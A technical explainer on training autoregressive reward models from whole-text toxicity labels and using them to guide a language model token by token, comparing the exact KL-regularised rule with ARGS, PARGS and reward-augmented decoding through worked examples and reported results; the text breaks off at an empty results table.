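# Autoregressive Reward Models Trained from Sparse Toxicity Labels to Guide Language Models

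## Guiding a text token by token when only whole texts are labelled

An autoregressive reward model is a neural network that scores an unfinished text each time a language model adds a token. Developers can use these scores to steer the language model as it writes, for example away from insults and threats, without retraining it. Annotators label whole comments and replies, and hardly ever unfinished sentences, so to train such a model, researchers have to derive scores for the beginnings of texts from labels on finished ones. Each of the several ways to do this relies on assumptions that the labels alone do not support.

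Language models trained on web text produce toxic passages even when nobody asks for them. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence beginnings from English web text and had language models continue each one 25 times by up to 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity classifier on a scale from 0 to 1. They reported the worst score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, produced at least one such continuation for 48% of the harmless prompts.

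Later papers reuse the prompts and usually add perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity is taken to mean more fluent text, so the measure guards against methods that avoid toxicity by producing gibberish. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, as their classifier. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity, despite its faults. Jigsaw will shut the service down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

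### How a language model picks the next token

At each step a language model reads the prefix, meaning the prompt plus whatever part of the response already exists, and turns it into a hidden state, a long vector of numbers. From the hidden state it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and starts again, until it draws an end marker or hits a length limit. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response y to the prompt x:

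p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Guided decoding adjusts the next-token probabilities after the language model, here called the base model, computes them and before a token is drawn. It multiplies the probability of each candidate token by some factor and rescales the results so that they add up to one, leaving the base model's weights unchanged. (Other methods, called representation editing, edit the hidden state instead.) The hard part is choosing the factor. Many insults begin with an innocent word, and ordinary sampling never takes a token back, so a good factor has to reflect the texts that are likely to follow a token as well as the token itself.

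### Two kinds of label and two senses of "sparse"

Toxicity labels come in two forms, one of which is a score on a single comment. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released nearly two million online comments with human labels. They counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a conversation. According to Hugging Face's *civil comments* page, a comment's toxicity label is the fraction of annotators who called it toxic, so 0.7 means seven in ten did. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, trained their reward model on this collection.

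The other form of label is a pair of texts, one toxic and one non-toxic, with no number attached to either. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method ARGRE, uses such pairs. The non-toxic texts in its main dataset come from Wikipedia, and PPLM, an older steering program, generated the toxic counterparts.

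Authors call both kinds of data sparse, which can mean either that there are few labels or that each label covers a whole text and none of its parts. The ARGRE pairs are sparse in both senses. Xiao and colleagues use 2,000 of them in their main experiments and as few as 100 in a further test. The two million comments are sparse only in the second sense, because each has one toxicity score for the entire comment.

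More data directly fixes a shortage of labels, but it is less obvious how it helps when the labels cover only whole texts. A single toxic label on "you people are idiots" is compatible with attributing all the toxicity to the last word, or a quarter of it to each of the four. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) argues that a label on the finished text does not uniquely determine how to divide the reward among tokens, and that a model can infer a division only by adding structure from data or prior knowledge. Large datasets supply some of that structure. If nine in ten comments with a certain opening are toxic, the opening is informative even though no annotator labelled it separately.

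### From labels to a reward

Before a label can guide anything, it has to become a number that a program can compute for new text. With comment scores this is ordinary regression: the network predicts the score. Pairs need a loss that uses only the order of the two texts, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry loss, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking from paired comparisons. For a prompt x with a non-toxic response y⁺ and a toxic response y⁻, it is

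loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The function σ converts the gap between the two rewards into a probability that the non-toxic text is the better one. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while the same gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13. Training therefore pushes the reward of the non-toxic text above that of the toxic one, and pushes hardest on pairs the model ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change it, and the absolute level of a Bradley-Terry reward has no meaning.

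Xiao and colleagues describe the usual network for this as a copy of the base model with one trainable linear layer on top, which turns the final hidden state into a single number. When trained on complete responses, it is a sequence-level reward model. The loss covers only complete texts, so the model's scores for unfinished ones are unreliable.

### Reward minus β times divergence

Suppose for now that a good reward r(x, y) for finished responses is available. Maximising it without restraint would be a mistake, because the writer could then exploit errors in the reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Even a flawless reward would be satisfied by one bland sentence repeated forever. The standard remedy is to charge for departures from the base model. Among all distributions q over responses, find the one that maximises

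average reward under q − β · KL(q ‖ p).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under q of log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ). It is zero when q equals the base model p and grows as q favours texts that are unlikely under p. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

This problem has an exact solution, and *EXACT* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Treat the probability q(y | x) of each response as a separate unknown, and add a multiplier λ for the condition that they sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(y | x) to zero gives

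r(x, y) − β · ( log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Solving for q, and choosing λ so that the total is one, leaves

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Each response's base probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding 10 to every reward would multiply each product and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(10/β), and leave q unchanged. A Bradley-Terry reward is therefore good enough here, even though its overall level is arbitrary.

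Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives an identity that shows why no other distribution does as well. For any q, the objective equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of q from the solution, so any q that differs from the solution scores lower. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory in the 2000s by Emanuel Todorov and, independently, Bert Kappen, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

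### The exact rule for the next token

The solution describes whole responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Sampling complete texts from the base model and reweighting them would work in principle, but it would discard most of the generated text. Guiding the model token by token instead requires next-token probabilities that make the finished texts follow q.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from the probability that a response drawn from q begins with a given prefix. That is the sum of q(y | x) over all the ways of finishing it. Write s for the prefix. In every term of the sum the base probability splits into the probability of writing s and the probability of the completion given s. The part for s comes out in front, and what remains is an average over completions:

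q(s) = p(s) · W(s) / Z(x), where W(s) = the average of exp(r/β) when the base model completes s.

Now extend the prefix by one candidate token v and divide the probability of the longer prefix by that of the shorter one. Z cancels, and the quotient is the next-token probability:

q(v | s) = p(v | s) · W(s, v) / W(s).

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a sampler can ignore it, multiply each token's base probability by the average of exp(r/β) over the texts the base model would write after that token, and rescale at the end. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule from reinforcement learning, working backwards from the last token, and credit it to earlier work. They note that it holds because appending a chosen token to a prefix always gives the same new prefix.

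The rule requires a prefix value rather than a reward for the token itself. A prefix value estimates how well a response will score once the base model has completed it from that prefix.

For example, suppose a base model opens a reply with either "you" or "they", each with probability 0.5. The text turns toxic with probability 0.9 after "you" and 0.1 after "they", so half of the base model's replies are toxic. A clean text gets a reward of 1, a toxic text gets 0, and β is 0.5.

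With these numbers, exp(r/β) is e² ≈ 7.39 for a clean text and 1 for a toxic one. The weight of "you" is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 7.39 ≈ 1.64, and the weight of "they" is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 7.39 ≈ 6.75. The two base probabilities are equal, so the new probability of "you" is 1.64 / (1.64 + 6.75) ≈ 0.195, and the probability of "they" rises to 0.805.

That change alone would lower toxicity to about 26%. But guidance continues through the rest of the reply, lowering the chance of a toxic ending from 90% to about 55% after "you" and from 10% to about 1.5% after "they". Overall toxicity is therefore 0.195 · 0.55 + 0.805 · 0.015, or about 12%, which matches the result of the formula for whole responses, 1 / (1 + 7.39).

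The optimum leaves 12% of replies toxic because, at this β, removing the last toxic replies would increase the divergence penalty by more than it would raise the reward. A model that produced only clean texts, in the proportions in which the base model writes them, would have an average reward of 1 and a divergence of 0.69. Subtracting β times the divergence gives a net of 0.65. The exact solution has an average reward of only 0.88, but its divergence is 0.33, so its net is 0.72. Anyone who finds 12% unacceptable would do better to lower β or reject toxic replies outright than to look for a better sampler.

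In this example, the final reward can also be divided among tokens by giving each one β times the logarithm of the ratio of its guided probability to its base probability. "You" gets −0.47 and "they" gets +0.24. Over a whole reply, these terms sum to the final reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, a standard result that *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* restates. The same word can get a different amount if the base model or β changes.

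### The average reward is close, but not the same

Exact guidance computes the value of a prefix by averaging exp(r/β) over the base model's possible endings, then taking the logarithm and multiplying by β to return to the scale of rewards. This gives about 0.25 after "you" and 0.95 after "they". *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) instead defines the value as the plain average of the final reward when the base model continues from the prefix, which gives 0.1 and 0.9. The gap is larger after "you" because clean endings are rare there, and exact guidance gives them more weight than their probability under the base model, since the guided model will steer towards them.

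| β | Guidance strength 1/β | "you", exact rule | Toxic replies, exact rule | "you", plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no guidance | 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.315 | 27% | 0.310 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.195 | 12% | 0.168 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.114 | 1.8% | 0.039 |

The two rules nearly agree under mild guidance but differ more as guidance strengthens. The exact rule never lowers the probability of "you" below 0.1, the share of clean replies that begin with it, while the plain average pushes that probability toward zero. The plain average therefore removes harmless sentences that begin with a word common in insults, along with the insults themselves. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Zhou and colleagues report higher accuracy at a smaller divergence than earlier methods built on the plain average, but they tested on mathematics problems, and their method also differed in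 its training loss and in how it collected data.

### β means opposite things in different papers

In the table, as in Xiao and colleagues' work, β multiplies the divergence. The guidance strength, which is the factor on the reward, is therefore 1/β, and a smaller β means stronger guidance. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, multiply the divergence by 1/β instead, so their solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(βr). Their β = 2 is equivalent to β = 0.5 in the example. Deng and Raffel also multiply the reward by β, so a higher value means stronger guidance, while Zhou and colleagues write η for the weight on the divergence.

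A single paper can use two of these symbols. Xiao and colleagues set β to 1 when generating text and use a separate βr of 0.05 in the training loss. A statement that a method "works best at β = 1" therefore means little without the formula. The same strength can also steer text by different amounts with different reward models, since one may give scores between 0 and 1 and another between −20 and 20.

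### Why the prefix values have to be learned

The exact rule is infeasible to compute by brute force because, as Rashid and colleagues point out, the sums over completions grow exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a continuation of 20 tokens can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. Sampling requires less computation, but still a lot. Trying 100 completions for each of 20 candidate tokens, at each of 20 steps, means generating 40,000 completions to write one short reply. An autoregressive reward model avoids this work by predicting a score from the prefix alone at every token.

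When labels are strictly toxic or clean, the weight in the exact rule is t + (1 − t) · exp(1/β), where t is the probability that the base model's completion turns out toxic. Exact guidance therefore needs only a network that estimates t, and the same network works for every β. With graded labels, such as the fraction of annotators who objected, predicting the average score is not enough. Two prefixes can have the same average but different weights, because one may lead to uniformly mediocre texts and the other to a mix of good and bad ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore learn the whole distribution of final rewards.

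The estimates also depend on whose completions the network is trained on. The rule calls for completions by the base model, but Civil Comments contains text that people wrote while arguing with each other on news sites. A network trained on it learns how often those commenters become toxic after a given opening. If the base model writes more or less politely than they do, its prefix values are different, and adding more comments won't correct the difference.

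## A sequence-level reward model applied to unfinished text: ARGS

A developer who already has a reward model for complete texts can score a prefix without further training by treating it as a finished text. *ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses this approach. It trains an ordinary sequence-level reward model on complete responses with the Bradley-Terry loss, then applies it to the unfinished response at every step of generation.

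### The scoring rule

At each step ARGS takes the k tokens with the highest probability under the base model, appends each of them to the prefix s, and computes for each candidate v

score(v) = log p(v | s) + w · r(s, v),

where r(s, v) is the reward model's score for the extended prefix and w is the guidance strength. The greedy version picks the candidate with the highest score. A second version draws a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random.

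At τ = 1, the second version multiplies each candidate token's base probability by exp(w · r(s, v)), where r(s, v) is the reward model's score for the unfinished text s followed by the candidate v. Exact guidance instead multiplies it by the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of that text. With w = 1/β, the two factors are guaranteed to be equal only at the last token, when nothing remains to complete.

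Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that pairs each prompt with two assistant responses, one of which crowd workers marked as more helpful and harmless. The base model was LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred responses. The reward model scored the preferred response higher in 75% of held-out pairs. With w = 1.5, k = 10 and a limit of 128 new tokens, the average reward rose from 5.73 with unguided greedy decoding to 6.87 with ARGS.

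The same reward model guided the writing and graded the results, so the gain is weak evidence that people would prefer the guided responses. It does suggest that the prefix scores carry some information, since choosing tokens by random scores would hardly raise the final text's reward. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the ARGS response at least as good as the greedy one 64% of the time. The figure was 54%, also counting ties, against responses sampled randomly from the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

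### Why the prefix scores may be arbitrary

In their Theorem 1, Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give a prefix any value. In the proof, they write the score of a text as a sum of rewards, one per token. Training constrains only the total for each complete response, so a four-token response gives one equation with four unknowns, which is not enough to determine the individual rewards.

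Suppose training gives "you people are idiots" a score of −3, and each word is one token. Token rewards of 5, 5, 5 and −18 add up to that score, as do four rewards of −0.75. Both sets give the same training loss, because the loss depends only on the total. But with the uneven rewards, the prefix "you people are" scores +15, so ARGS would strongly favour an opening that leads to an insult.

Rashid and colleagues describe the extreme case in which the whole reward falls on the last token. Every prefix then scores 0, so ARGS adds the same amount to every candidate and the base model is effectively unguided until the final token. In the running example, where exact guidance at β = 0.5 lowered toxicity from 50% to 12%, "you" and "they" would both keep their probability of 0.5. If the next token ends the reply and determines whether it is toxic, guidance at that token still lowers toxicity to 55%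 after "you" and 1.5% after "they", or about 28% overall. In a longer reply, with the insult before the last token, toxicity would stay near 50%.

### Letting prefixes inherit the label

To pin the prefix scores down, Rashid and colleagues add a Bradley-Terry loss at every prefix length i:

loss at length i = −log σ( r(x, first i tokens of y⁺) − r(x, first i tokens of y⁻) ).

If annotators preferred one response to another, each prefix of the first counts as better than the equally long prefix of the second. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption and that people would find it hard to compare unfinished texts directly. When two responses open with the same words, the shared prefixes get the same score and the loss stays at 0.69, so the model learns nothing from them. To save computation, they train on a random sample of prefixes. On a summarisation task, a sample twice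 the size of the original dataset worked about as well as one three times the dataset's size.

Their Lemma 2 establishes what this training achieves with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. For two prefixes s₁ and s₂,

σ( r(s₁) − r(s₂) ) = the probability that a response beginning with s₁ beats one beginning with s₂.

The scores are no longer arbitrary, but the probability refers to responses in the dataset rather than the base model's completions, and the gap differs in size from what exact guidance requires.

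Suppose each training pair in the running example consists of one clean and one toxic reply, drawn at random. Nine in ten clean replies begin with "they", and nine in ten toxic ones begin with "you". Among pairs whose replies begin differently, the clean reply is the one with "they" 81 times out of 82, so the learned reward gap between the two openings is log 81 ≈ 4.4. At a guidance strength of 1, this gap cuts the probability of "you" from 50% to about 1%, although a tenth of clean replies begin with it. Halving the strength happens to give the correct 10%. The lemma therefore supports the ranking of the two openings, but the right strength must be found by trial and error.

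Rashid and colleagues concede a further gap in Theorem 3. Exact guidance divides the probabilities of two prefixes under the same distribution q, but their method divides probabilities from two different distributions. The numerator comes from the optimal distribution over texts of i tokens, as if writing stopped there, and the denominator from the optimal distribution over texts of i − 1 tokens. In general, the resulting sampler does not correspond to any single trade-off between reward and divergence. The two distributions would be consistent if exp(r/β) for each prefix equalled the base model's average of exp(r/β) over the next token, but the loss does not enforce this. They defend the ratio as a compromise that lets the method run in reasonable time.

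A year later, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticised their own repair in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. A dataset might contain three comparisons, in which the best response beats response A, and A beats both B and C. If the best response shares its opening with B and C, that opening wins only one of its three comparisons against A's opening. The trained model therefore scores it lower, even though it leads to the best response. Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal. If the goal is to match exact guidance, which also gives an opening a low score when the base model usually continues it badly, the low score is wrong only if B and C are more common in the dataset than in the base model's own writing.

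Their replacement, FaRMA, trains the score of each prefix to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions, and hence the score of its best possible completion. This target is poorly suited to toxicity because almost any opening has some polite completion. "You" and "they" would get the same score, so the reward model would again give no guidance on the first token.

### What the repair gained in experiments

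Rashid and colleagues compared their repaired method, PARGS, with ARGS on three datasets of paired responses. TL;DR consists of Reddit posts to summarise, HH is the helpful-and-harmless dialogue data, and UltraFeedback contains general instructions. A separate sequence-level reward model scored the outputs. The table shows average rewards over 100 prompts, with standard errors between 0.2 and 0.3 on TL;DR, about 0.2 on HH and about 0.1 on UltraFeedback.

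| Task | Base model | Guiding reward model | No guidance | ARGS | PARGS, greedy | PARGS, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | GPT-2 Large | DeBERTa-v3-large | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| HH | Llama-2-7B | DeBERTa-v3-large | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.88 |
| UltraFeedback | Zephyr-7B | Phi-1.5 | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

ARGS beats unguided sampling on all three tasks, so its prefix scores are probably not just noise. Because ARGS chooses tokens greedily, comparing it with the greedy version of PARGS is the cleanest test of training on prefixes. In that comparison, training on prefixes helps clearly on summaries and a little on UltraFeedback, and makes no difference on dialogue. Even the sampling version of PARGS is not significantly better than ARGS on dialogue (p = 0.46).

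GPT-4 rated PARGS above ARGS in 73% of the summaries, 49% of the dialogues (with 11% ties) and 42% of the UltraFeedback responses (with 23% ties). On English-to-German translation, ARGS scored below unguided greedy decoding and PARGS scored above it, but the differences were within the reported uncertainty.

The 2025 paper repeated two of the comparisons with other base models. The gap shrank on TL;DR, where ARGS averaged 1.46 and PARGS 1.56, and grew on dialogue, where they averaged 1.41 and 1.63. With standard errors near 0.2, neither difference is clear. Both methods took about half an hour to write 100 summaries, compared with two minutes without guidance, because the reward model had to score ten candidates for each token. FaRMA, which scores the entire vocabulary in one pass, took five minutes and scored 2.05.

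### Gibberish at high strength

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) used ARGS as a baseline in *GenARM*. For short HH answers, they kept Khanov and colleagues' strength of 1.5. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, requires longer answers, and ARGS wrote gibberish at that strength, so they had to reduce it to 0.4.

This is unsurprising given the scoring rule. Suppose the reward model scores one candidate 2 points too high. At w = 1.5, greedy ARGS will pick it over another candidate up to exp(3) ≈ 20 times as probable under the base model. At w = 0.4, the limit is exp(0.8) ≈ 2.2 times. Such errors have more chances to occur in a long answer, and every badly chosen token becomes part of the prefix. The text probably drifts further from the complete, fluent responses on which the reward model was trained, which makes the next error more likely.

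The original paper shows milder symptoms. Khanov and colleagues found that the average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, and responses strayed from the prompt when w was too large. One of their showcase answers, generated at w = 1.5, recommends leather gloves and then begins seven sentences in a row with "They are also".

Models trained on prefixes are still sensitive to guidance strength. In a separate test on summaries, with ten candidates per step, PARGS averaged −0.02 at a strength of 0.5, 3.88 at 2 and 2.65 at 2.5. Users of either method must find a workable strength for each reward model and task. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which still includes ARGS as a baseline, sets w to 1.0 on HH-RLHF and 0.5 on four other benchmarks.

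### Arbitrary in theory, often informative in practice

Theorem 1 describes what the training loss permits, but real networks can do much better than the worst case. A reward model uses the same weights to score prefixes and complete texts, so a comment that breaks off after an insult will probably score much like a complete comment containing one. The theorem allows this but doesn't guarantee it.

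Several groups have measured how well the score of a partial response matches the score of the finished one. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.51 between the score of a response's first block of tokens and its final score, rising to 0.97 by the third block, on 50 HH-RLHF prompts. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports 0.81 for the first 100 tokens, but some of the responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical, which raised the correlation.

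Correlations across prompts can also be misleading, because a reward model may score all answers to some prompts higher. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same prompt, and still finds a positive correlation between the scores of partial and complete responses. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) reports that these scores match more closely as the prefix grows, and that the match is strong for segments that end at a natural break in meaning.

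Other measurements are less encouraging. *TreeBoN* (2024) tracked reward scores sentence by sentence and called the scores of partial responses "chaotic and not accurate", because a response that scored low midway could still end with a very high score. Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two truncated summaries looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of full summaries, but on only 43% to 50% of those cut at a quarter, half or three quarters of their length, which is no better than chance. The test used only 40 pairs in all, too few to settle much.

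ARGS also has to rank about ten continuations that differ in a single token, usually in the middle of a sentence. A reward model could show a good correlation and distinguish good half-written responses from bad ones, yet still rank these continuations very poorly.

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, cut both to the same length, and checked whether reward models still scored the preferred one higher. The models did so for 57% of pairs cut to 5 tokens and 60% of pairs cut to 50. Xie and colleagues consider this a serious defect, though even perfect prefix values would fall well short of 100%, because the rest of a response is often hard to predict from its first five tokens. Xie and colleagues' own models, trained on prefixes, reached only about 65% at 50 tokens.

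Their tests of ARGS gave mixed results. On AdvBench, a set of requests for harmful content, ARGS lowered the share of successful attacks on a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 58% to 52%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 54% to 45.5%. One plausible reason is that harmful text tends to be recognizable early, while a wrong step in a calculation may not be noticeable until the final answer. If so, toxicity is a comparatively easy case for a reward model trained on complete texts.

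Xie and colleagues also tried training on prefixes with inherited labels, but got the opposite result from Rashid and colleagues. On HH-RLHF, with a three-billion-parameter base model, GPT-4 rated plain ARGS at least as good as unguided writing 56% of the time. With inherited-label training, this fell to 46%, and one output, a recipe for scrambled eggs, ended in "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." The two groups used different reward models and base models, which may explain the conflict.

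To address this, Xie and colleagues discard every pair of prefixes whose inherited label disagrees with a second, larger reward model, and give more weight to the pairs on which that model is confident. This brought the figure to 57%, barely above plain ARGS. The larger model was also trained on complete responses, so the method relies on the kind of prefix score that Theorem 1 leaves undetermined.

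## Giving every prefix its comment's score: reward-augmented decoding

When every comment has its own toxicity score, a developer can train a network to predict the whole comment's score from each of its prefixes, without comparing pairs of texts. Deng and Raffel built reward-augmented decoding (RAD) on this idea.

Training on every comment's labels together brings the network's predictions close to prefix values, even though the individual targets make little sense. If 80% of annotators called a comment toxic and it opens with "I", the target after "I" alone is 0.8. But many harmless comments also open with "I", and training on their labels lowers the prediction.

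### The comments and the network

The reward model starts as GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Deng and Raffel replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score, then fine-tuned the model for five passes over the two million comments in the Civil Comments dataset. According to Hugging Face, these comments appeared on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017.

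Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers rate each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. 8% of the comments count as toxic. The workers followed the rating guidelines of Perspective API, the classifier later used to score RAD's output. The reward model and the classifier are therefore based on the same definition of toxicity, which probably makes RAD look somewhat better than an unrelated classifier would.

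The dataset also has labels for six narrower attributes, such as threats and insults. The released reward model has an output for each of the seven labels, according to IBM's *RAD*, a documentation page for a steering toolkit that includes the method. Only the toxicity output guides the text. On test comments, the model's mean squared error was 0.0147, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale.

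### A loss on every prefix

For a comment of l tokens with label y, let r₁, r₂, …, r_l be the network's scores after one token, two tokens and so on. The loss is

loss = [ 1·(r₁ − y)² + 2·(r₂ − y)² + … + l·(r_l − y)² ] / (1 + 2 + … + l).

Deng and Raffel call this a cumulative squared error. The prefix of t tokens has weight t, divided by the sum of all the weights so that they add up to one. In a comment of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

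Suppose "you people are idiots" has a label of 0.9 and the network scores its four prefixes 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.25, 0.16 and 0. Weighted by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, they add up to a loss of 0.134. The network could bring this to zero by predicting 0.9 from the first word on, but that would increase its loss on every polite comment that begins with "you".

The growing weights make sense because a longer prefix gives more information about the label. In a comment of 100 tokens, the 50 longest prefixes have 75% of the weight and the one-token prefix has 0.02%.

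In RAD, unlike in ARGS, every prefix of every training comment has a target, so the scores of common prefixes are no longer arbitrary.

### Why the score becomes an average

Consider all the comments that share some prefix. The network sees the same input each time and must give the same score r, although the labels differ. If a comment with label y has weight λ at that prefix, the total loss there is the sum of λ(r − y)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

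Σ λ(r − y) = 0, so r = Σ λy / Σ λ.

*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) shows that the best score for a prefix is the weighted average of the labels of the comments that begin with it. If the weights were equal, this would be the average toxicity of those comments.

The weights aren't equal, however, because the loss divides by a sum that grows with the square of the comment's length. Suppose "you people" opens a 4-token comment labeled 0.9 and a 19-token comment labeled 0.1. The prefix has weight 2/10 in the first and 2/190 in the second. The weighted average of the labels is 0.86, while the plain average is 0.5. RAD's score for an opening therefore depends mostly on the short comments that begin with it.

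A bigger problem is that RAD averages over what news commenters wrote rather than over the base model's own completions. Rashid and colleagues draw the same contrast between RAD, which learns from texts in a dataset, and Controlled Decoding, which learns from the base model's completions.

The running example shows how much this can matter. The base model turns toxic 90% of the time after "you" and 10% of the time after "they", and the guidance strength is again 2.

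Suppose first that commenters behave exactly like the base model and that all comments have equal weight. With a reward of 1 minus toxicity, "you" gets 0.1 and "they" gets 0.9. RAD multiplies their probabilities by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 and e^1.8 ≈ 6.05, so the probability of "you" falls from 50% to 16.8%. If the next token settles whether the reply is toxic, guidance at that token leaves 55% of replies toxic after "you" and 1.5% after "they", as before. Overall, about 10% of replies are toxic.

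Exact guidance left 12%. RAD left less, but it departs further from the base model. Exact guidance is defined by average reward minus the divergence penalty, and RAD is no improvement on that measure. It scores 0.716 against 0.717 for exact guidance, a tiny difference at this strength.

Now suppose that commenters are more polite than the base model and turn toxic 20% of the time after "you" and 5% after "they". The rewards are then 0.8 and 0.95, and "you" keeps a probability of 43%. Even if RAD scored finished replies perfectly, about 24% of them would be toxic, so the network guides this base model poorly even though it has learned the comments correctly.

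Averages over comments also reflect the comments' topics. Borkan and colleagues found that 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A network that learns this difference will raise its toxicity score as soon as a text mentions gay people, before any insult appears. RAD would then steer the base model away from the subject, even from neutral or friendly sentences about it.

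### Choosing the next token

Like ARGS, RAD separately appends each of the base model's k most likely tokens to the text so far. The reward model scores the k extended texts for toxicity. According to IBM's documentation, the program clips each score to the range from 0 to 1 and subtracts it from 1, so that a high reward means a non-toxic text. It then multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(β · reward), sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and samples a token.

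Suppose the text so far is "you people are", and the candidates include "idiots", with probability 0.3 and toxicity score 0.9, and "wrong", with probability 0.2 and toxicity score 0.2. At β = 10, the factor is e¹ ≈ 2.7 for "idiots" and e⁸ ≈ 2,981 for "wrong". "Wrong" goes from two-thirds as likely as "idiots" to about 730 times as likely.

β is the guidance strength here, and the values in use are far higher than those in the running example. The sample commands in Deng and Raffel's code set k to 20 and β to 50, and their experiments go up to 500. At β = 50 a difference of 0.01 between two candidates changes their relative probability by a factor of 1.6, and a difference of 0.12, the size of the model's typical error, by a factor of about 400.

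That would ruin the text if the errors for different candidates were unrelated. But the candidates differ only in their last token, so the reward model probably misjudges them in much the same way, and rescaling cancels any error they all share.

The plain average also differs most from the exact rule at strengths this high. In the running example, RAD at β = 50 would almost never generate "you", even to begin a clean reply.

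### Reusing earlier computation

Deng and Raffel reduced the computation needed to score 20 candidates at every step by choosing GPT-2 as the network. The vectors GPT-2 computes for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding a token leaves the earlier vectors unchanged. The program can store those vectors and compute only the new token's. Many text classifiers compute each token's vectors from the tokens on both sides, so they have to process the whole text again whenever it grows.

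For a continuation of 20 tokens with 20 candidates per step, excluding the prompt, a program would process 20 · (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 4,200 tokens without stored vectors and 400 with them. For k candidates per step and a continuation of m tokens, storing the vectors makes the work grow with km instead of km². The same property helps in training, since a single pass over a comment produces the scores of all its prefixes.

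The program has to copy the stored vectors for every candidate, and Deng and Raffel acknowledge that this takes up GPU memory and reduces the number of texts a machine can generate at once.

They estimate the remaining extra computation by counting arithmetic operations. Scoring 20 candidates with GPT-2 Small takes about 3.4 billion operations per output token. GPT-2 Large, a base model with 774 million parameters, needs 1.42 billion to produce that token, so generating text with RAD takes 3.4 times as much computation as generating it without guidance. Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model needs 129 billion operations per token, so RAD raises the total to only 1.03 times the unguided amount. By the same count, the ratio for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model would be about 1.26.

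### What RAD achieved

Deng and Raffel tested RAD on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with GPT-2 Large generating the usual 25 short continuations for each. The table compares RAD with two other methods. DExperts, like RAD, acts during generation. It shifts the base model's probabilities using the difference between the predictions of a language model trained on non-toxic text and one trained on toxic text. Quark instead retrains the base model, using Perspective scores as feedback.

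| Method | Worst toxicity per prompt, average | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
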